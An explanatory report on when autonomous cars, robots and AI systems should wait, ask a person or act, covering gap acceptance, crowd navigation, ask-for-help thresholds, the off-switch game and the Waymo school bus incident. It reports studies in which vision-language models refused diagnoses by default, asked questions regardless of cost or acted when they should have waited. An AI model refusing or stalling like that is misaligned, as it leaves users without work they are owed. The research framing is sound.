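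Delay can also harm civilians. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) contrasts tactical patience with the view of General Townsend, who said in 2017 that the best way to end the suffering in Mosul and Raqqa was to win there and "do it fast". But his argument is about the length of a campaign, so a commander could accept it and still take another hour to decide on a single strike.

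Jacqueline Viteznik's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, published by the US policy group ARI, proposes a minimum decision time of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would not cover systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, and commanders could waive it when necessary. Viteznik concedes that too long a delay could give an advantage to adversaries that don't impose one.

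The evidence for a five-second minimum is indirect. It comes mainly from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars, who gained little awareness of the situation in under three seconds and kept improving up to about seven. Viteznik also cites an American Patriot missile battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, when the operator had less than ten seconds to prevent it and failed. A five-second minimum would stop a machine from acting before anyone could read its recommendation, but it would not ensure a sound judgement. It would have made no difference in Kabul, where the observers needed far longer.

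Dennis Phua, in RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), suggests asking whether a response is visible to others, whether it is reversible, and whether it commits a government or narrows its later options. A government that receives an AI-generated warning of an attack can quietly alert its own staff while it checks the warning. Moving troops is riskier because the other side may respond in a way that seems to confirm the warning. These questions may be more useful than a fixed delay because they help a government identify what it can safely do during the pause.

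### How long should a car wait for a gap?

Vehicle planning can measure patience as a length of time. Traffic engineers call the time between one vehicle and the next a gap, and the shortest gap a driver will accept the critical gap. For a left turn from a side road onto a two-lane main road, the US *Highway Capacity Manual* uses a base value of 7.1 seconds. A simple planner can apply the same rule by predicting when the next car will arrive and going if the gap is long enough.

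The British engineer William Adams worked out in 1936 how long this takes in random traffic. If q vehicles pass per second and the driver needs a gap of τ seconds, the average wait is

W = (e^(qτ) − 1 − qτ) / q

The table shows the result for two levels of traffic.

| Gap required | Average wait, 600 vehicles an hour | Average wait, 1,200 vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 3 seconds | 8 seconds |
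| 7 seconds | 6 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 9 seconds | 12 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 11 seconds | 21 seconds | 103 seconds |

Raising the requirement from seven seconds to nine adds about 6 seconds to the average wait in the lighter traffic and 27 in the heavier. A safety margin that causes little delay on a quiet road can hold up a whole street at rush hour, which is one reason companies such as Waymo have moved towards more decisive driving.

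Human drivers tend to accept shorter gaps the longer they have waited. In random traffic, the time already waited doesn't help predict when the next good gap will come, so it gives an autonomous car no reason to accept a smaller one. A growing queue behind the car may justify a smaller gap, because each further second of waiting then delays more people. Even so, Howard's limit on imposed risk suggests a minimum gap that applies however long the queue is.

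### Creeping forward

The gap rule assumes that the car can see the approaching traffic. At the dead traffic lights, the parked lorry blocks the car's view to the left, but the car can see more by edging forward. Roboticists call this information-gathering motion, and a POMDP can represent it.

Creeping forward lets the car see further along the lane past the lorry. Suppose the nearest corner of the lorry is 4 metres to the left of the car's sensor, and the middle of the traffic lane is 2 metres beyond the lorry's outer side. If the sensor is still *a* metres short of that side, it can see 4 × (*a* + 2) / *a* metres along the lane. That is 8 metres from 2 metres back, 12 from 1 metre, 20 from half a metre, and 84 from 10 centimetres. A view of 84 metres gives about six seconds' warning of a car travelling at 50 km/h.

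The first metre of creeping therefore adds only 4 metres of view, while the next 90 centimetres add 72. A planner that considers one small movement at a time may assign little value to creeping and stay where it is, so it has to evaluate the whole manoeuvre. If the sensor is on the roof, 2 metres behind the front bumper, the bumper will be in the path of traffic before the sensor can see past the lorry. A sensor on the front corner avoids this.

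Creeping can also reveal what other drivers intend. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues programmed a simulated car to find out whether a human driver was paying attention. The car edged towards the driver's path and monitored the reaction, which revealed more than passive observation did. On a real road, this test is acceptable only if the car can still stop safely when the other driver isn't looking.

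### Plans that postpone the commitment

Watching from a moving car is harder because the distance to any danger is shrinking. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and someone is standing at the kerb by a pedestrian crossing 30 metres ahead. In about a second, it will be clear whether the person is going to cross. A planner that prepares for the worst case will brake for everyone standing near a road, while one that acts on the most likely outcome will drive on and may have to brake hard if the person steps out.

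A contingency plan has one first step, followed by a different branch for each outcome. Here the car could ease off slightly for one second, slowing to 9 metres per second. If the person steps out, the car can still stop with gentle braking of about 2 metres per second squared. If the person stays on the kerb, the car has lost very little speed. If the car instead held its speed for two seconds, it would have to brake hard, at 5 metres per second squared, and soon afterwards it could no longer stop in time.

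If the person crosses with probability p, the planner chooses the first step and both branches together to minimise

C(first step) + p × C(stop) + (1 − p) × C(go)

where C is the cost of each part in lost time and discomfort. It also requires both branches to be safe. A low probability of crossing therefore reduces the weight of the stopping branch in the sum, but it doesn't permit a first step that makes stopping impossible. Jason Hardy and Mark Campbell developed a planner of this kind in *Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2013), with a shared opening section and a separate path for each prediction of how other road users would move.

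This comes close to a formal version of tactical patience. The car delays its commitment for a stated time and does something useful meanwhile, and the planner checks that the delay fits within the slack. The weak point is the assumption that the uncertainty will be gone when the branches separate, since a person at the kerb may still be looking at a phone a second later. The planner then needs either another shared step, here slowing down further, or a default branch to follow if the uncertainty remains.

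### The freezing robot problem

Once a crowd becomes dense enough, a robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours, although people walk through the same crowd without difficulty. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010).

Part of the cause seems to be uncertainty. Suppose a robot predicts a person's sideways position with a standard error that grows by a quarter of a metre for every second it looks ahead. At four seconds, the standard error is 1 metre, and the zone that contains the person with 95% probability is almost 4 metres wide. One pedestrian is then enough to block a corridor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this the "uncertainty explosion".

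Trautman and Krause argued that even perfect predictions of each individual would not solve the problem. If two people are walking towards a robot half a metre apart, their present paths leave no room between them for a robot 70 centimetres wide. But each of them would move aside a little as the robot approached. A planner that predicts people's movements separately from the robot's own can't take this into account.

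A 2023 experiment supports their argument. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Sriyash Poddar, Christoforos Mavrogiannis and Siddhartha Srinivasa gave a robot an advanced model of pedestrian movement. The model predicted people's movements well in the laboratory, but the robot was no safer or more efficient than when it assumed that everyone would keep the same speed and direction.

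Trautman and Krause's solution, interacting Gaussian processes, predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case the paths a person might walk. The model multiplies the probabilities of the individual paths by a factor ψ, which is close to one if everybody keeps apart and close to zero if any two paths collide:

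P(all paths) ∝ ψ(all paths) × p(robot's path) × p(person 1's path) × p(person 2's path) × …

With the two people half a metre apart, it is fairly probable that each will shift 20 centimetres and the robot will pass between them, because 20 centimetres is a small change to a normal walk. The robot takes the first step of the most probable combination of movements, observes what people do, and recalculates.

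Trautman and Krause's planner chose paths about as good as those of real pedestrians, or better, when tested on recordings of people entering and leaving a building. They later worked with Jeremy Ma and Richard Murray to complete 488 runs with a real robot in a university cafeteria. At densities near one person per square metre, an extended version of the method performed about as well as a human operator steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended version, so excessive caution about other people's paths didn't make the robot safer in a moving crowd.

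Other researchers try to keep the robot away from places where it might freeze. *Frozone* (2020) predicts where pedestrians will leave the robot stuck or in their way, and steers around those areas early. It reports over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in difficult scenarios. This requires less of the pedestrians, but it only works if there is space to go around them.

Relying on cooperation is also risky because some people don't make room for the robot. A child may not notice it, and a blind person may not know it is there. The robot can treat cooperation as one branch of a contingency plan, moving forward slowly enough to stop if the person doesn't step aside. If it cannot stop in the remaining space, it should not rely on the person to move.

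*Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) points out that interacting Gaussian processes should work for people in motion, but that some situations need more complex social behaviour. For example, two people standing and chatting in a doorway may have no reason to move until the robot makes clear that it needs to get through. Earlier researchers had therefore let robots ask for permission to pass, or use speech and a light touch to clear the way. In one of these studies, combining speech and touch unfroze the robot and also improved people's opinion of it.

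## When should a robot ask a person instead of deciding alone?

A person's answer is another kind of observation, like a report in the tiger problem. But answering takes the person's time, and the answer may be vague or wrong. The robot therefore has to compare its chance of being right without asking with its chance after asking, and decide whether the improvement justifies the interruption.

### A threshold for asking

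*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) works out this comparison for a robot arm that has just failed at a task, for example by dropping a jar. The arm has a prepared repair for each possible cause, such as squeezing harder if its grip was too weak. It can pick a repair itself or first ask a person what went wrong. The right repair carries a penalty of 1 point. A wrong one adds 10 more because the robot has to undo it and start again, and asking adds 3 for the interruption. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time.

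Let p be the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right. Acting on it then costs, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

If the robot asks, it follows any definite answer and uses its own diagnosis when the answer is useless. The average cost is

3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The expected losses from acting and asking are equal when the robot's accuracy, p, is 5 / 8.5, or about 0.59. Below that, the robot should ask. At 40% accuracy, the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should start the repair.

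The threshold simplifies to

p* = (q − k / w) / (q + r)

where q is the chance of a correct answer, r the chance of a wrong one, k the price of a question and w the extra cost of a wrong repair. The cost of the right repair cancels out. The table shows the threshold for Pathak and Krishna's person and for a less reliable one, who is right 60% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 25%.

| Price of a question | Ask below this accuracy if the person is right 80% of the time | Ask below this accuracy if the person is right 60% of the time |
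|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 59% |
| 3 | 59% | 35% |
| 6 | 24% | never |
| 10 | never | never |

Asking isn't always worthwhile, even when it carries no penalty. The more reliable person's definite answers are correct 94% of the time (0.8 / 0.85). That is the threshold when there is no penalty, because a robot that is right more often would do worse by following those answers.

The penalty for asking should also include the wait for an answer. Suppose the stopped arm blocks a packing line, and each second of delay adds 0.1 to the penalty. A 30-second wait then raises the penalty from 3 to 6 and lowers the threshold for acting alone from 59% to 24%. A robot that is right half the time should therefore ask when nobody needs the line and act when someone does, as long as a wrong repair carries the same penalty in both cases.

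### Do AI models ask at the right moments?

Pathak and Krishna tested whether AI models follow this rule. They simulated failures, so they knew the cause of each one. In some, the arm dropped an object because its grip was too weak, the object was too heavy or the surface was too slippery. In others, it could not find the object, for example because something hid it or the light was poor. They gave six open vision-language models, which process both images and text, eight frames from each failure and a list of possible causes, with "cannot be determined" as an option.

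Three of the models seemed cautious and almost always refused to name a cause, while the other three nearly always named one. But the caution depended largely on where "cannot be determined" appeared in the list of answers. When Pathak and Krishna moved it from the end to the beginning, refusals fell from 78–100% to 0–6% in three of the six combinations of model and failure type they tried. One model then chose the second option in 33 of 35 cases, whatever it was. Two models from Nvidia's Cosmos family kept refusing to diagnose dropped objects in every version of the list. The smaller one also usually refused when the pictures did show the cause.

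The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. One model gave 50 out of 100 for every dropped object, and another gave 100 even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. The only informative signal was the probability that one model, Pixtral, assigned internally to its answer, and it was informative only after the researchers supplied readings from the arm's force sensors.

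In a further test, the models could either name a cause or ask a question, and the prompt stated the penalties. A model that diagnoses dropped objects correctly 32% of the time should ask if the penalty for a question is less than about 5.3, and otherwise name a cause. Pathak and Krishna tried question penalties of 1, 3, 6 and 10. Three models asked every time at every penalty, and another asked in only 19–29% of cases even when the penalty was low. None of the six models adjusted its behaviour correctly to the penalty.

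Asking still helped. The four models with usable results chose the right cause in 70–81% of the cases where they asked, about as often as the answers they received were right. But those answers came from a script standing in for a person, and it named the cause in nearly the same words as the list. In a follow-up test, the script only hinted at the cause, with replies such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". One model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%, while the other two did about as well as before.

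For dropped objects, the robot often had a better source of information than a person. A small program trained on the force readings identified the cause 99% of the time, compared with at most 55% for programs trained on pictures. One of the six models was right 31% of the time from pictures and 51% with the force readings added. If taking a reading adds a penalty of 0.5, it still lowers this model's average total penalty by 1.5. Asking a person lowers the total by about 2.4 if each question adds 3, but raises it by about 0.6 if each question adds 6. Using the small program would lower it by over 6, so an engineer should check for unused sensor data before adding a help button.

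These results come from simulated failures, scripted answers and only 35 or 36 test cases per failure type. The models had 7 to 16 billion parameters, which is small for late 2026, so larger ones may do better. Pathak and Krishna recommend that operators stage failures of each type before putting a robot to work, measure how often its diagnosis is right, and use that figure to set the threshold. Operators would have to measure again whenever the software, the surroundings or the costs change.

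A larger model also had trouble holding back in an experiment with a real robot arm. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave a 122-billion-parameter model pictures of a table before and after a person moved something. The model had to plan a helpful next step or return "wait". The researchers instructed it to wait if more than one move was plausible, and described doing nothing as correct when no move was possible.

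In 60 cases, waiting was the only correct response. For example, the person put down a scoop that was no use for anything on the table. The robot still picked something up in 23% of these cases. This rose to 50% when the researchers added a request that stated the task, and to 40% when they added a vague request for help, though the rise to 40% could be due to chance. A request seems to make the robot more likely to act, even when nothing on the table fits the request.

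The software around the model may have contributed. To save time, it cuts the model's reasoning short once the same object has come up three times in a row, and the model can then no longer choose to wait. Keeping "wait" available until the arm starts to move would be safer.

### Other ways to trigger a question

Pathak and Krishna's threshold requires a cost for every outcome, which designers often don't have. KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), lets them choose a success rate instead. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's scores into a shortlist that contains the right option with a chosen probability. For a rate of 90%, it works roughly like this:

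1. Engineers collect, say, 99 situations in which they know the right action, and record the score the robot's language model gives that action in each.
2. They find the highest cut-off that at least 90 of the 99 scores reach. Suppose it is 0.2.
3. In a new situation, the robot shortlists every action that scores at least 0.2.
4. If the shortlist contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

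Suppose someone asks for "the cup" and there are two on the table. If the red cup scores 0.5 and the blue one 0.4, the robot asks which one to bring. If they score 0.85 and 0.1, it brings the red one.

The shortlist will contain the right action at least 90% of the time, on average, even if the scores are poor. If the scores are useless, the shortlist meets this guarantee by including nearly every action, so the robot asks nearly every time. The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the 99 examples, so it doesn't extend from a tidy kitchen to a crowded workshop. Because the 90% is an average over all situations, the robot may do much better with cups than with knives. For the robot to complete 90% of its tasks correctly, the person also has to choose correctly from the shortlist. Pathak and Krishna point out that the method doesn't minimise losses. With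 the same target, the robot asks equally often whether a mistake would spill some water or break the arm.

A stuck robot has no reason to ask for help from a person who can't give it. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which the robot can either keep exploring or alert a human supervisor. The hidden state includes whether help would be useful at that moment. Their software learned from recorded missions when to send an alert. During training, it also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with help.

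They compared this method with a simple rule that sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored no new area for 10 seconds. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged Spot robot while checking the labels it gave to objects it detected. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions.

| Average per session | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
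| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 52 | 44 | 39 |

With learned alerts, the robot covered 14% more ground than with the simple rule and interrupted supervisors less. Supervisors also had a higher workload with no alerts than with learned alerts, because they had to keep checking whether the robot was stuck. However, the experiment covered only one kind of task, and supervisors' trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

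A robot can also require greater uncertainty before asking again soon after a question. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, for a kitchen robot that guesses which dish a person is making. The robot calculates the entropy of its guesses, a measure of how evenly its belief is spread over the possible dishes, and asks when the entropy exceeds a threshold that represents the burden of interrupting the person. The threshold is high right after each question, then falls steadily to a minimum.

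If four dishes are equally likely, the entropy is at its maximum. If one has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, the entropy is 68% of the maximum, so the robot has to wait longer before asking again. In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot asked roughly two questions per session. Its average number of mistakes fell from 4.9 without questions to 4.1 with them, or 3.1 with a larger language model. But entropy doesn't show whether the uncertainty matters yet. A robot unsure whether the person wants red or white sauce can still boil the pasta, and should ask later.

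Designers can also limit how many questions the robot may ask. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that can ask about a person's general intention or about a specific task, but has to act on its best guess once it reaches its limit. In tests with simulated people, versions that could ask were generally more accurate than versions that couldn't, but asking the most questions didn't give the best balance between accuracy and interruptions. A limit prevents constant interruptions, but a robot that uses all its questions on breakfast may have to guess about medicines in the evening. It would be safer to reserve some questions for irreversible actions, or to let the robot do nothing when it has no questions left.

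He and colleagues score each version by dividing its accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 50% of the time without asking must reach 75% to justify one question every two steps. If it is already right more than half the time, asking at every step can only lower its score, even if the answers raise its accuracy to 100%. The formula is useful for comparing robots that ask many questions during low-stakes chores, but it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake does.

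### What is a veto worth?

Sometimes the robot understands the situation but doesn't know what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act immediately, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The person knows the action's value to them, U, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. Switching off is worth 0.

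A rational person allows the action only when it does some good. Compared with the robot's best decision on its own, the gain from offering a veto is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's distribution. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose a cleaning robot finds papers on the floor beside a bin. Throwing them away is worth 10 if they are rubbish, which has a 70% chance, and −10 if they are not. Throwing them away without asking is therefore worth 4 on average. Proposing it to a rational person is worth 7, because the person would refuse if the papers were not rubbish. The gain of 3 is the probability of harm times its size (0.3 × 10), the same as the quasi-option value of waiting for certain information.

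If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the gain falls to 3 − 10e. It is 2 when the person errs one time in ten, and disappears at three in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model has no cost for asking, but subtracting a price c gives

Δ = 3 − 10e − c

With one error in ten, the robot should therefore ask only if the interruption costs less than 2.

In this example, asking helps only if the person errs less often than the robot, because both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose instead that the robot is 95% sure the papers are rubbish, but throwing away important ones would lose 100. Acting alone is worth 4.5 on average. Proposing the action to a person who errs one time in ten is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 100, or about 8. Asking is therefore worth up to 3.5, even though the person errs twice as often as the robot. Most of the person's mistakes would only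 leave rubbish on the floor, whereas the robot's would destroy important documents, so an engineer has to compare the consequences of mistakes as well as their rates.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

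Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's choice depends strongly on the true value. The second is the loss if the overrides were random, regardless of the action's value.

Even with a perfectly rational person, the gain from asking shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more certain. It is 0.40σ when μ is zero, 0.08σ when μ is σ, and 0.008σ when μ is 2σ. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.05σ, it is worthwhile in the first two cases but not in the third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because it has little doubt about what to do and the toddler can't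 judge its driving.

Designers could make a robot ask more often by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this reduced the robot's usefulness, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the normal distribution and model of human error they used are usually unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any robot belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

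People can also give an order by mistake, so a robot may need to check before obeying. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, calculate how many times the robot should ask for confirmation in a simple model where any failure to confirm sends the person back to the start. If each further step reduces the value of the result by 1%, the best number of confirmations is zero for a person who errs 1% of the time, one at 10% and two at 20%. It is back to one at 48% and zero at 50%, where confirmations are no better than coin tosses. The formula assumes that each error is independent, but a second confirmation adds little if the person clicks "yes" out of habit.

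### When a mistake is irreparable

A robot can accept a small risk of destroying a document because it can carry on afterwards. That reasoning fails when a single mistake could be a catastrophe from which it cannot recover. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each decision instead of adding up gains and losses. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each decision has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one, and less than one chance in 20,000 of getting through 10,000.

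Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, but should need to do so less and less often. The agent can't learn by trial and error, because an untried action might be catastrophic. They first prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's advice also works in similar situations. The formal condition is that using advice from situation x′ in situation x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is fixed. Suppose a robot has learned to lift a box safely, and L is 0.001 per centimetre of height. Using the same method on a box 3 centimetres taller adds at most 0.003 to the risk. This limit rises with the difference in height, so the robot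 should ask again if a box is much taller.

The mentor's way of deciding must also be simple enough for a program to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that works under these conditions. As the number of decisions grows, both the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks for help approach zero. The result on total risk is much stronger than a low average error rate, which would still allow an occasional catastrophe.

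The assumption about similar situations can fail if the robot's sensors miss something important. For example, a beaker of acid may look identical to a beaker of water on camera. The robot also learns to be about as safe as its mentor, so it will be careless if its mentor is. The theorem describes what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit, so it can't be used to estimate how many questions a hospital should expect in the first week. The model also assumes that the mentor always answers before the situation changes, which a person in a control room often can't do.

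## How quick and how reliable is the human reviewer?

Companies that run driverless cars publish little about how often their remote reviewers are right or how long an answer takes. In the best-documented case of a wrong answer, a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, requested human review and then drove on illegally.

### The school bus in Austin

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the sequence of events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, which are hinged stop signs on the side of the bus. The street has no central divider, and Texas law required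 drivers to stop and stay stopped.

1. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

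There was no crash. The Waymo was right to pause and request review of the one fact that determined whether it was allowed to go, but the review led it to go when it should have waited. Waiting for the bus to leave would probably have taken a minute or so.

It is less certain that the car would have stayed stopped without the answer. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in December 2025, Waymo acknowledged that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and set off again too early. But the company had already updated the software by then, so the car in Austin should have had the correction.

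The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No", how long the reply took or what the pictures showed. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), staff of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated pictures. Neither explanation seems likely, because Waymo's assistants without US licences work in the Philippines, and the stop arms were out for the whole episode, so slightly old pictures should have shown them too. The assistant may have thought the bus's signals were inactive because four drivers had just passed it, but that is a guess.

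The NTSB has so far published only its preliminary report of 3 March 2026, which gives no probable cause. Investigators have since added a 25 March incident to the same inquiry (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months and notes that the board's recommendations are not binding.

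Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the correction. The Austin case shows that a reviewer can reverse a correct pause, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

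### Where the seconds go

A remote answer takes time at each of five stages. The car sends its pictures, a person notices the request, works out what is happening and decides, and the answer travels back. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar sequence for remote driving, in which the operator receives a notification and assesses the situation before sending any command.

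Markey's office asked the companies about network delay, which covers only the first and last stages. The figures are for one direction.

| Company | One-way network delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 milliseconds (median) |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 milliseconds (median) |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the person, 80 back |
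| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | no figure |

These numbers measure transmission time, which is only part of the wait for an answer. In the collected replies to Markey (Aurora, 2026), only Waymo described the whole interval from request to advice. It wrote that this takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but gave no worst case.

If a complete answer takes five seconds, the network accounts for 0.3 seconds when the assistant is in the US and 0.5 seconds when the assistant is in the Philippines. Moving an assistant from the Philippines to the US would therefore shorten the wait by 4%. The assistant spends nearly all the remaining time noticing, understanding and deciding.

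Markey's office argues that even milliseconds matter when a car needs guidance in sudden danger, and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A car at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in five seconds, so a reviewer who needs that long is too slow to prevent a collision, whatever country they work in. Waymo wrote that it doesn't use remote assistance to prevent collisions. The 300-millisecond figure matters more for Tesla, whose staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Tesla gave no figure for its own delay.

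For a stopped car, outdated information is a bigger problem than the network. If a reviewer studies a picture for five seconds and then answers "clear", they are describing the junction as it was five seconds ago. The car has to check again for anything that could have changed, such as a cyclist coming into view.

All seven companies refused to say how often people intervene. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an assistant replies.

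Waymo's staffing figures set an upper limit on how much human help each ride can get on average. The company's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time and more than 400,000 rides a week. That staffing provides about 11,800 working hours a week, or at most 106 seconds per ride, including idle time and unrelated jobs such as checking whether a cabin is clean. So people cannot be guiding these cars for most of the journey, but there would still be enough time for ten ten-second answers on every ride.

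Waymo also wrote that it measures each assistant's correctness and handling time, but its letter doesn't include the figures. A designer needs almost exactly those figures to set a threshold for asking.

### Can the vehicle catch a wrong answer?

According to Markey's office, every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Aurora's lorries follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Zoox wrote that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the assistant had seen outdated pictures. Waymo described a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

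The Austin car followed the wrong answer anyway. The case does cast doubt on the assurances, as Markey's office concludes, but they may still be accurate for the kind of error they describe. When an assistant proposes a path, the car can compare it with the obstacles its sensors detect. In Austin the assistant answered a question of fact, and the NTSB mentions nothing blocking the Waymo's lane, so a check for obstacles would not have ruled out driving past the bus.

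A car that asks because it can't tell whether the lights are on has no independent way to verify the answer. It can still weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the bus's signals are active, and the reviewer answers wrongly 5% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

The car should stay where it is because there is still almost a one-in-three chance that children are boarding. For that chance to fall to 1%, the reviewer would have to be wrong no more than about once in 900 answers.

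A second reviewer who also says "No" would reduce the probability from 32% to about 2%, if the two reviewers make mistakes independently. But two people looking at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake. It would be safer to accept "Yes, the signals are active" from one person but require a second opinion or a new view of the bus before acting on "No", because a wrong "No" could kill a child and the extra wait does little harm.

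### How quickly do drivers inside the car respond?

Researchers have timed drivers taking over from automated cars far more often than they have timed remote assistants. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent or they had practised, and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) also found that non-driving tasks made takeovers worse.

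The slowest responses matter more for safety than the average. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A system that allowed only the average time would regularly hand over control before some of these people were ready.

A driver can also grip the wheel before understanding the traffic. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the positions and speeds of the other cars. Position accuracy levelled off with clips of 7 to 12 seconds, but speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

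This is probably the better comparison for a remote assistant, who also joins a scene without having seen what led up to it. Checking whether a bus has its lights on should take less time than reconstructing a motorway scene, but judging whether the car can merge into moving traffic may take just as long.

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, requires Level 3 cars to give drivers a minimum time to respond when asked to take over. The car must keep driving while it waits and strengthen its warning no later than four seconds after the request begins. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request began, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

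For an event known in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's usual upper limit for this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. The system must therefore issue the request more than half a kilometre ahead.

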